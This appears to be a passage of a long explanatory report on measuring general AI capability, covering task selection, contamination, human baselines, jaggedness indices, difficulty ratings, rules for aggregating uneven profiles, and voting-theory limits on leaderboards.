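Most of these batteries leave out physical tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. Marcus and Brundage did not want their bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The coffee test, by contrast, is mainly physical. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot, but leave out touch and smell for now because it is unclear how much they matter to intelligence.

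Leaving out physical tasks suits the Levels of AGI ladder, which doesn't require them, but not OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on economically valuable work. Nursing, building and cooking are all economically valuable, and tasks done entirely on a computer can test at most part of them.

Tasks that people find easy are more likely to be left out by accident. Factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. If everyone gets full marks on a test, their scores can't correlate with their scores on other tests, so the test drops out of the analysis. Paid work has a similar gap, since few clients pay for what they could easily do themselves. Yet most of what people do in a day is easy for them, and easy tasks have often exposed surprising weaknesses in AI. Burnell and colleagues therefore want each battery to include tasks from easy to very hard. Hendrycks and colleagues'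 question about the glass bottle serves the same purpose.

Testers can go too far the other way by choosing tasks because AI systems fail at them. Language models helped make tasks harder during reviews of APEX-Agents, a battery of work in banking, consulting and law. Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this made the tasks unlike normal work. Tasks chosen this way are useful for tracking progress, but a low score on them partly reflects how testers chose them.

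### Categories and weights

Once testers have chosen the tasks, they usually sort them into categories and average the category scores. Giving each category equal weight is less neutral than it seems, because the average depends on where the tester draws the boundaries. An imaginary system that scores 90 each in knowledge, literacy and mathematics, 60 in reasoning, and 20 each in working memory, long-term storage and retrieval averages about 56 across the seven categories. If the tester merges the three memory categories into one, with a score of 20, the average rises to 70.

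| Categories | Scores averaged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All seven separate | 90, 90, 90, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 56 |
| Three memory categories merged | 90, 90, 90, 60, 20 | 70 |
| Three school subjects merged | 90, 60, 20, 20, 20 | 42 |
| Both groups merged | 90, 60, 20 | 57 |

The system's answers are the same in every row, but its average ranges from 42 to 70. If all its scores had been 60, every row would average 60, so the problem arises only with uneven systems.

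The same choice appears in the real lists. Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into three domains, which gives it 30% of the total. Their weights within domains are just as open to argument. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately counts for 1%, the same as planning. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and recommend publishing all ten domain scores alongside the total. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not averaging their faculties, though they still have to combine the tests within each one.

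Another way to weight tasks is by price. When the Remote Labor Index launched, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of what clients had paid for the whole set ($1,720 of $143,991). Weighting by price also changed the order of the systems, since Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5 (2.1% against 1.7%) but earned less ($858 against $1,180). This weighting is useful to someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could take over, but it makes less sense as a measure of generality, because one project worth $10,000 would count as much as fifty worth $200.

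### Private items and training to the test

If a system saw a battery's questions during training, a problem known as contamination, its score partly reflects memory. Hendrycks and colleagues assert that AI companies sometimes inflate their results by training on material very similar to the tests, though they don't measure how often this happens. They advise testers to reword the questions or use similar new ones and see whether the score drops.

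The more common defence is a held-out test, whose items stay private. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, and OpenAI has published only 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks. APEX-Agents, by contrast, is entirely public. Outsiders cannot check whether private items are fair or graded correctly, so Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. The items are also not fully private when a tester has to send them to a company's servers to test its model.

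A system with web access can also find answers online. Some of the original work for the Remote Labor Index exists online, so Mazeika and colleagues block the sites where they know it appears. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has already passed. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a system that can look up what happened.

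Keeping the items private doesn't stop developers from training towards the battery, because they can produce thousands of similar tasks and train their models on those. Whether this makes the score misleading depends on what the battery is for. If a developer trains a model on 3D modelling to raise its score on the Remote Labor Index, and the model can then do 3D modelling for new clients, the higher score is accurate.

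Practice makes a score more misleading when the task is a proxy for another ability. Few people need to solve abstract puzzle games, and a good score on them matters because it suggests an ability to learn. A model that has practised on thousands of similar games may do well without being any faster at learning unfamiliar things. For the same reason, psychologists rely on people not rehearsing for intelligence tests.

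Even with work samples, training towards the battery can make a system look more general than it is. A developer who concentrates on the 23 categories in the Remote Labor Index will raise the system's score without necessarily improving its performance in the other 41 categories on Upwork. Hiding the individual projects doesn't prevent this, because the list of categories is public. A tester can check for it by adding whole categories that developers don't know about and comparing the system's scores on the known and hidden categories. If the system does much worse on the hidden ones, its score on the known ones is a poor guide to its generality.

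### Whether any finite battery can stand for "most tasks"

Burnell and colleagues say that nobody could list every type of problem people can solve, but that alone doesn't rule out testing for generality with a finite set of tasks. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote from a thousand people chosen at random. If the projects in the Remote Labor Index were a random sample from a larger pool, Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is precise enough to show that it fell short on most of the pool.

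Testers have no agreed population of tasks to sample from, as pollsters do with voters. It is also unclear what counts as one task. Writing a letter could be a single task or hundreds, one for each kind of letter. A system that is good at letters and bad at arithmetic would succeed at "most tasks" on a list that split up letters and fail on one that split up arithmetic. Merged categories cause the same problem, but here there is no natural set of categories to return to. One theoretical answer is to test the system in every environment a computer could simulate and weight the results, but no tester can run all those tests.

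A tester can give "most" a clear meaning by naming a population, such as the projects clients post on Upwork in a given year, and sampling from it at random. The result then applies to that population. Mazeika and colleagues did something close to this, but they acknowledge that, because of what they excluded, even a perfect score would not show that a system could do most remote work.

The alternative is to test abilities that many tasks share and infer how the system would perform on the rest. That inference needs its own evidence when a system's abilities are uneven. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason for caution, because the time a project takes a person does not predict whether a model will succeed at it. A tester could check how reliable the inference is by using a system's ability scores to predict its results on a fresh random sample of tasks, and publishing the predictions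 before running the test.

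## Comparing scores with people to build a capability profile

A battery produces raw scores, such as 13 questions right out of 15. How good a score looks depends on which people it is compared with. At GPT-4's launch in 2023, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a US licensing exam for lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared GPT-4 with several groups of candidates. GPT-4 reached the 90th percentile only among people who take the exam in February, many of whom failed it the previous July.

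| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | Not given |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

By the percentile thresholds in Levels of AGI, GPT-4's exam performance is Expert compared with the February group, Competent compared with first-time candidates, and just short of Competent compared with those who passed. Martínez had to estimate some of these percentiles from limited data, so the difference between the 48th and 50th percentiles means little, but the difference between the 48th and 90th is much too large to dismiss for that reason.

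### Which people to compare with

In their 2023 scale, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill being tested, so the comparison group changes from one ability to another. Most adults in an English-speaking country can write English, but only a small minority can program. A system at the 50th percentile of both groups writes about as well as a typical adult there but programs better than nearly all of them. The tester also has to decide who counts as skilled. A programming baseline could include anyone who once took a course, or only people who program for a living.

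Burnell and colleagues would use the same demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the US) for every ability. They want a broad sample to capture the range of human ability. They set a minimum level of schooling because real situations often call for knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education.

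Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a description of a "well-educated adult" rather than a sample of people. A grader awards points for each listed task the system can do. GPT-5's total of 57% is a share of the available points, not a percentile. Nobody knows what real graduates would score, but few would get full marks. The tasks include giving the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council and finding the odd part in a piece of music. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not simply someone with a degree.

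An imaginary system shows how much the choice of baseline matters. *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) cites US Census figures for 2022, in which 9% of adults aged 25 and over had not finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree, leaving about 54% in between. Suppose that on an economics test the system outscores everyone who did not finish high school, 70% of those in between, 30% of college graduates and 5% of working economists.

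| Human baseline | System's percentile |
|---|---|
| All adults | 58th |
| Adults who finished high school | 54th |
| Adults with a bachelor's degree, one reading of "well-educated" | 30th |
| Working economists, one reading of "skilled" | 5th |

The system's percentile among all adults is 9 + (0.7 × 54) + (0.3 × 37), or about 58. Leaving out people who did not finish high school lowers it by only four points, because they are a small group. The effect would be larger in a country where fewer people finish high school, and Burnell and colleagues don't specify a country.

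One broad group of people is the better baseline for a capability profile, because the tester can then compare a system's percentiles across abilities. But percentiles in a broad group show little difference between high levels of skill. If hardly anyone in the group can program, every competent programmer or system will be close to the 100th percentile. To assess skilled work, the tester also needs to compare the system with people who do that work.

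### DeepMind's three-stage protocol

Burnell and colleagues first run the system on a broad set of private tasks for each of their ten faculties. The tasks vary in difficulty and also in format, because a quirk of one format, such as multiple choice, can raise or lower a score. The human sample does the same tasks under the same conditions. The tester then calculates the percentage of the sample that the system outperformed on each faculty, and these ten percentages make up the profile.

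Each faculty has several tests, so the tester has to combine their scores. The simplest way is to average them. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might be more reliable. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker.

They give three examples of profiles:

- **Below the median on at least one faculty.** The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations.
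- **Above the median on all ten.** The system is likely to perform well in many real situations.
- **At the 99th percentile on all ten.** The system can match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. The true share is higher, because people's abilities are correlated. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, the share would be one person in 11. Most people fall below the median on at least one faculty, so a single low score doesn't make a system less capable than a typical person.

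Burnell and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty in a profile. First, the tasks may be badly worded or too similar to one another. Second, a test may lack construct validity, meaning it doesn't measure the ability it is named after, perhaps because it also depends on other abilities or because the system saw the answers in training. Third, a generative model's performance can vary widely when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps. Repeating the test reduces the effect of this randomness but doesn't correct a test that measures the wrong ability.

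The human sample also adds uncertainty. With 300 randomly chosen people, a system that belongs at the median could easily place anywhere from the 44th to the 56th percentile. The 99th percentile is even harder to estimate because it depends on about the top three scores. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best human score, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify.

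### Measuring how jagged a profile is

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues measure a system's distance from people in standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. If x is the system's score on a task, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, the system's z-score is:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 0 means that the system matches the human average, and a z-score of 1 means that it is one standard deviation above. Some z-scores could be very large, and if no person can do a task, σ is zero and the formula divides by zero. Morris and colleagues therefore clip the z-scores at a limit such as 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.

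The clipped z-scores form the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the clipped z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of the clipped z-scores. A perfectly smooth system has an index of 0.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for American school students who qualify through an earlier contest. ARC-AGI-1 is an older ARC Prize test of visual puzzles.

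| | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | Average z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, the calculation is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher average and a lower index, so by this measure it is more capable and its abilities are more even. It improved most on the visual puzzles, where its predecessor was weak.

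Morris and colleagues present these figures as an illustration and don't endorse the two tests. The example still exposes problems that could affect a larger version. With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the z-scores, so it depends heavily on which two the tester picked. If the tester added a third task on which both models scored one standard deviation below the human average, the indices would become 1.41 and 1.35, and nearly all of the apparent smoothing would disappear.

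The example also compares the models with different groups of people on different tests. The mathematics baseline comes from competition entrants, who are far better at mathematics than most adults, while the visual puzzle baseline comes from a broader group. If the mathematics baseline came from adults in general, and they averaged one correct AIME answer with a standard deviation of 1.5, both models would have mathematics z-scores above 8, which clipping would reduce to 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would rise from 1.50 to 2.01 without any change in its answers.

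Clipping would also hide Gemini 3 Pro's improvement in mathematics, since both models would get a 3. A later model could become far better than people at mathematics without changing the index. This is a serious drawback, because Morris and colleagues hope that changes in jaggedness will give early warning of dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th human percentile, which correspond to z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1. That would make the limit easier to interpret, but clipping would still hide any differences above it. They also mention a method based on medians, which extreme scores affect less.

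The index measures only unevenness, so a low index doesn't show that a system is capable. A system two standard deviations below the human average on every task has an index of 0, and so does one two standard deviations above it. Morris and colleagues intend this, but the tests' minimum and maximum scores also distort the index. On the two tests in their example, a program that got every question wrong would have an index of 0.52 and a perfect system would have 0.47, so both would appear more even than either Gemini model. A tester should therefore always report the average z-score with the index, and preferably the whole profile.

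### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Percentiles and z-scores both require people to take every test, which is slow and expensive. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each question on 18 scales, according to how much it demands of whoever answers it. Eleven scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill.

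Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. In the version Zhou and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*, roughly one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L. Almost anyone should be able to answer a level 1 question, one person in ten a level 2 question, and one in 1,000 a level 4 question.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with examples for each level. Five of the researchers checked 50 questions per scale. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 generally counts as good.

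To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They then plot the model's success rate against the level of demand and fit a curve. The model's ability is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a Meta model, answered 62% of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. If a tester filled the test with copies of the hardest questions, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

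Rating the difficulty of test questions helps explain results that seem contradictory. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on one test of mathematical reasoning and 13.3% on another. The harder test had many questions at about level 4 on the reasoning scales, close to the limit of the model's ability, while a typical question on the easier one was at level 2 or below. Across 15 models, size affected knowledge more than other abilities. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics, and at understanding what people think.

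Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict a model's success on new questions. For each model, they trained a predictor on the ratings of questions the model had already answered and whether it got them right. They measured how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 50%. The predictors averaged about 84% on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A predictor that used the text of the questions instead of the ratings did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on new ones.

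Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% "accuracy" on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. For GPT-4o, this seems to be the 88.2% that the *Nature* paper gives for familiar kinds of task. It is not the share of predictions that were correct. The 75% for new benchmarks is more relevant to a placement, which has to cover tasks outside the battery. That is clearly better than guessing, but many results could still differ from the predictions.

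The link between these scales and people is weak. Zhou and colleagues based the levels on a rule of thumb derived from education statistics, and left proper calibration to future work. For example, they suggest that the Sally–Anne task may be level 4 for understanding other minds, which would mean that only one person in 1,000 could answer it. In this task, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. Most children can do this by about the age of five. The battery also has very few good questions at level 5 or above, so it would need harder ones to measure the strongest models of 2026.

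In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (2026), Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method to employment. They profiled six AI systems on 18 capabilities, including working memory and other basics that employers take for granted in adults. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how much each capability mattered in their work. The systems' scores varied more across capabilities than across model families, so models from different companies had broadly similar strengths and weaknesses.

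Prunty and colleagues also used a language model to rate the questions, which could be circular when the tested systems are also language models. They reply that the model only applies instructions written by human experts, and that such ratings agree well with experts' own. That is a reasonable defence of the ratings, but it doesn't show that the levels match what people can do, because Prunty and colleagues set the levels "intuitively", according to how many people they thought would reach each one. They note that people could answer selected questions from the battery. Until a representative sample of people has done so, a tester can't convert an ability of 4.3 into a human percentile, or use it to decide whether a system is Competent or Expert.

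## Turning an uneven profile into one level

Turning a profile into a level requires an aggregation rule. The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models show how much the level depends on the rule chosen. Each domain is worth ten points, so nine points appear here as 90%.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
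| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are historical, since newer models have replaced both systems. They are still a good example because GPT-5's range from 0 to 100.

### Five rules applied to GPT-5

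In the formulas below, s₁ to sₙ are the scores and n is the number of domains. The last column shows what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 and nothing else changed.

| Rule | Formula | GPT-5 | With storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 57 | 60 |
| Count | Number of scores at or above a pass mark, here 50 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0 | 54 |
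| Harmonic mean | n / (1/s₁ + … + 1/sₙ) | 0 | 49 |
| Minimum | The lowest score | 0 | 30 |

The average is a compensatory rule, so GPT-5's full marks in mathematics offset its zero in storage. The minimum is a floor rule. By that rule there was no progress at all between GPT-4 and GPT-5, because both scored zero on storage. The geometric and harmonic means fall between the two. They allow some compensation but penalise low scores heavily, and a single zero brings either of them down to zero. (Strictly, the harmonic mean is undefined in that case, because the formula divides by zero.)

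The number of domains a system passes depends on the pass mark. GPT-5 scores at least 50 in five of the ten domains, which is not "most" of them. With a pass mark of 40, it passes eight, because three more of its scores are exactly 40.

### What "most tasks" means

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) assigns a system the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2026, Morris and colleagues cited that paper for a different rule, in which the system's weakest ability sets its level.

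The two rules can give very different results. Suppose a system's percentiles among skilled adults on ten abilities are 95, 95, 93, 93, 92, 92, 91, 91, 60 and 10, and even its weakest ability matches an unskilled person's.

| Share of abilities that must reach the level | Placement |
|---|---|
| More than half | Level 3, Expert |
| At least 90% | Level 2, Competent |
| All | Level 1, Emerging |

The two papers may be closer than this suggests. The 2023 paper also says that the required share will be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, since people also perform inconsistently across tasks and are still generally intelligent. It adds that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which is close to a floor rule. The 2026 paper gives no formula for the floor, which could be the lowest single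 score or the level a system reaches almost everywhere.

All three placements come from the same rule, but each requires a different share of abilities to reach the level. Neither paper sets that share, and the 2023 paper calls it an open research question. A rating of "Competent by the Levels of AGI" is therefore incomplete unless the tester states the share required.

### Fourati's measure and the problem of zero

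Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average can make a system look general when it fails completely at something essential. The proposed alternative uses the generalised mean, a formula that includes most of the rules above as special cases:

Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Mₚ is the average of the scores when p is 1 and their harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati considers the average too generous and the minimum too insensitive, because the minimum changes only when the weakest score does. The measure therefore averages Mₚ over all p from −1 to 1.

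By this measure, GPT-5 scored 24% and GPT-4 scored 7%. Fourati used an earlier version of the GPT-5 scores, which totalled 58. With the later scores, GPT-5's result is about 23%.

Zero scores would reduce much of the calculation to zero, so a tiny number has to replace them. Fourati gives this number as 0.000001. The published geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 is consistent with that value on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.0001 on the percentage scale. The next table shows how much the result depends on this number.

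| Value used for storage | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 57 | 15 | 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 54 |

A system that fails every storage task could reasonably get a score of either 0.0001 or 1, and the choice changes Fourati's measure by 13 points. A lenient grader could change it even more, because one extra point out of 100 would raise storage from 0 to 10, adding one point to the average and about 25 to Fourati's measure. With storage at 30, the profile is still very uneven, but the measure is only six points below the average. So for GPT-5, the measure mainly reflects whether a score is zero, and much less how uneven the other nine scores are.

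The strict rules also produce lower scores when they are applied to narrower abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning, which combines five narrower skills, but it scored zero on one of them, adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the five would be 19%. For hearing, the same method lowers the score from 60% to nearly zero.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a model solves is a different quantity from its progress towards AGI, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched a rule that gives higher scores.

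### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The best argument for compensation is that people and machines often get round a weakness. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone who is bad at remembering to do things later but makes up for it with careful planning. Language models can similarly keep a long record of earlier work in their input instead of storing it in long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one uses a lot of computation and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. Where a workaround succeeds, though, there is no reason to ignore it in a ladder that ranks systems by what they can do.

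A strict floor would also exclude nearly everyone if it covered many abilities. When abilities are moderately correlated, one person in 11 is above the median on all of 10 abilities, but only one in 101 is above the median on all of 100. Adding tests can only reduce a system's lowest score or leave it unchanged, so a more thorough tester would tend to assign lower levels.

Random error makes this worse. Suppose a system's true score is 60 on each of ten tests, and each result has a standard error of 5 points. The average will usually be within about two points of 60, but the lowest result will be about 52 on average, even though the system is no weaker on that test than on the others.

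The argument for rating a system by its weakest ability is that some tasks need several abilities at once. In another of Prunty and colleagues' examples, a person with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the physical routine. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They say that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

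The geometric mean ranks systems by their chance of finishing a job, assuming that the job needs all ten abilities, each score is the chance that one ability is good enough, and failures are independent. Under those assumptions, the chance of finishing is the product of the ten scores, and the geometric mean is the tenth root of that product. The average has no such meaning for a job like this. But few jobs need every ability in a battery, and GPT-5 was useful for many that don't need long-term memory.

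Both arguments are right about some tasks, so no single rule for combining abilities will be right for all of them. Testing whole tasks avoids some of the problem, because the results already reflect any bottlenecks and workarounds. The tester still has to decide what share of tasks a system must complete to reach a level, but no longer has to guess whether good planning makes up for poor memory.

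### What voting theory adds

Some leaderboards avoid adding up scores and instead combine rankings. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

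- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, so adding a third model cannot change it.

Leaderboards that use win rates violate the last condition. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tasks. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models are compared on nine tasks, and then a fourth, model D, is added.

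| Tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after D arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 5–7 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 8–9 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A and B initially tie, with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons. Adding D puts B ahead, with 19 wins out of 27 to A's 16. (The paper's fraction for A corresponds to 17 wins, which is an error.) A and B themselves have not changed, and their order on every task is the same.

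A level based on win rates against other models could change just because a competitor released a new model, which is a good reason not to use win rates. A comparison with a fixed group of people doesn't have this problem.

An average of scores depends on the scale used. This weakness is related to the problem Arrow's theorem describes, although the theorem does not cover averages of scores. On Zhou and colleagues' difficulty scale, the average of level 2 (one person in 10) and level 4 (one in 1,000) is level 3, or one person in 100. Averaging 10 and 1,000 directly gives one in 505. Averaging the levels is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of 10 and 1,000, so choosing a scale can amount to choosing a rule for combining scores.

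Zhang and Hardt also measured how much rankings on 18 existing benchmarks could shift after changes that should make no difference, such as adding random labels to a task. The more the model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the less stable its overall ranking was. This is a problem for tests of generality, which have to cover very different abilities to be useful.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking models by majority vote across measures can produce a cycle. On a logic test that measured accuracy, speed and length of output, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. A search among measures of accuracy and efficiency found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark.

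However, they also found that cycles disappear when the rankings have enough structure. One sufficient condition is that the models can be lined up in a single order so that each measure ranks one model highest and ranks the models on each side of it lower the further away they are. This condition held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A tester can check for it before relying on a majority vote.

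Win rates are harder to rig than the average, the median score or a majority vote, though an irrelevant competitor can change the ranking they produce. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a benchmark of 24 tasks, the median model needed training on 22 tasks under win rates, 13 under the average, and 12 under the median score or a majority vote.

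### Which rule predicts success at work

The obvious way to settle the argument is to test which rule best predicts how systems do on real jobs. Nobody seems to have done this yet, though Prunty and colleagues came close in August 2026. They used a generalised mean to combine their capability profiles with the employees' answers and rate each of the six systems on 18 work activities. Their main results use the geometric mean, and they then varied the mean's exponent, p, to see what would change.

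Of the 15 pairs among the six systems, nearly 12 on average kept the same order throughout. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed first for 17 of the 18 activities. This shows that the ranking is fairly stable, but not that it is correct, because the ratings were not compared with anyone's results at work.

Prunty and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 artificial systems whose capabilities they knew. They generated test answers under several rules, then estimated the capabilities from those answers. The average correlation between true and estimated capabilities was 0.79 when strengths fully offset weaknesses and 0.84 under the rule they adopted, which gives extra influence to the weakest capability. But each time they used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them. The result therefore helps in choosing an estimation method but can't show which rule real work follows, which they leave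 to future research.

Rankings may be stable because some systems are better than others at most things, and most rules will put a system first if it leads almost everywhere. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a study of 16 systems, found that a single statistical dimension explained 67.1% of the variation in scores across benchmarks, but only 32.0% across individual tasks.

Knowing how systems rank is little help in assigning them levels. A weakness that every system shares doesn't affect their ranking, but it can keep all of them from reaching a level. GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 in every domain, so it ranks at least as high under all five rules, but its score ranges from 0 to 57 depending on the rule.

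A useful experiment would need systems that the rules rank differently. Researchers could publish each rule's predictions for a new sample of paid projects, then have the systems do the work. If the average predicted the results better than the geometric mean, that would be evidence that strengths make up for weaknesses in that kind of work.

### Testing whether a placement depends on the rule

Until there is such evidence, a tester should choose a rule before seeing the scores, then check how much the level changes under other rules. The ten-ability profile, for example, came out as Expert, Competent or Emerging depending on the rule.

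1. **Change the required share.** Work out the level when more than half, at least 90% and all of the abilities must reach it. If the three results agree, the tester can publish one level with some confidence.
2. **Leave out each ability in turn.** Without the ability at the 10th percentile, the lowest score is 60 and the strict floor gives Competent instead of Emerging. For GPT-5, leaving out storage raises the average from 57 to 63, but raises the geometric mean from 15 (with 0.0001 for zero) to 58.
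3. **Move the scores within their margins of error.** Four of the abilities are at the 91st or 92nd percentile. If their true values were three points lower, only four of the ten would reach the 90th percentile, and the system would no longer be Expert even by the most generous count.
4. **Redraw the categories.** Merging or splitting related abilities changes how many of them count as passes, just as it changes an average.

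If the level changes, the tester should publish the range and name the abilities responsible. "Expert on eight of ten abilities, Emerging on one" is more useful than any single level. The tester should also retest the weakest ability with new tasks before lowering the level because of it, since the lowest score in a battery is the most likely to be partly due to bad luck or a bad test.

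## Whether generality can be measured as a quantity

Every rule for combining scores mixes how strong a system's abilities are with how wide a range of tasks they cover. A system that is fairly good at everything can have the same average as one that is excellent at half the tasks and useless at the rest. A tester with a separate measure of generality could report breadth alongside the level. Researchers have tried to measure generality by averaging a system's success over every possible environment, by checking whether it solves easy tasks before hard ones, and by looking for a common factor behind many systems' scores.

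### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt comes from Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- **π** is the agent, and **Υ(π)** is its universal intelligence.
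- **μ** is an environment, such as a game. It takes turns with the agent, sending observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. The total can never exceed 1.
- **E** is the set of all such environments that a computer can simulate.
- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

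Legg and Hutter cannot weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

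In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent player would notice and change the guess. Suppose the only environments are this game with coins that always land heads, this game with fair coins, and chess. The program lengths and rewards below are invented.

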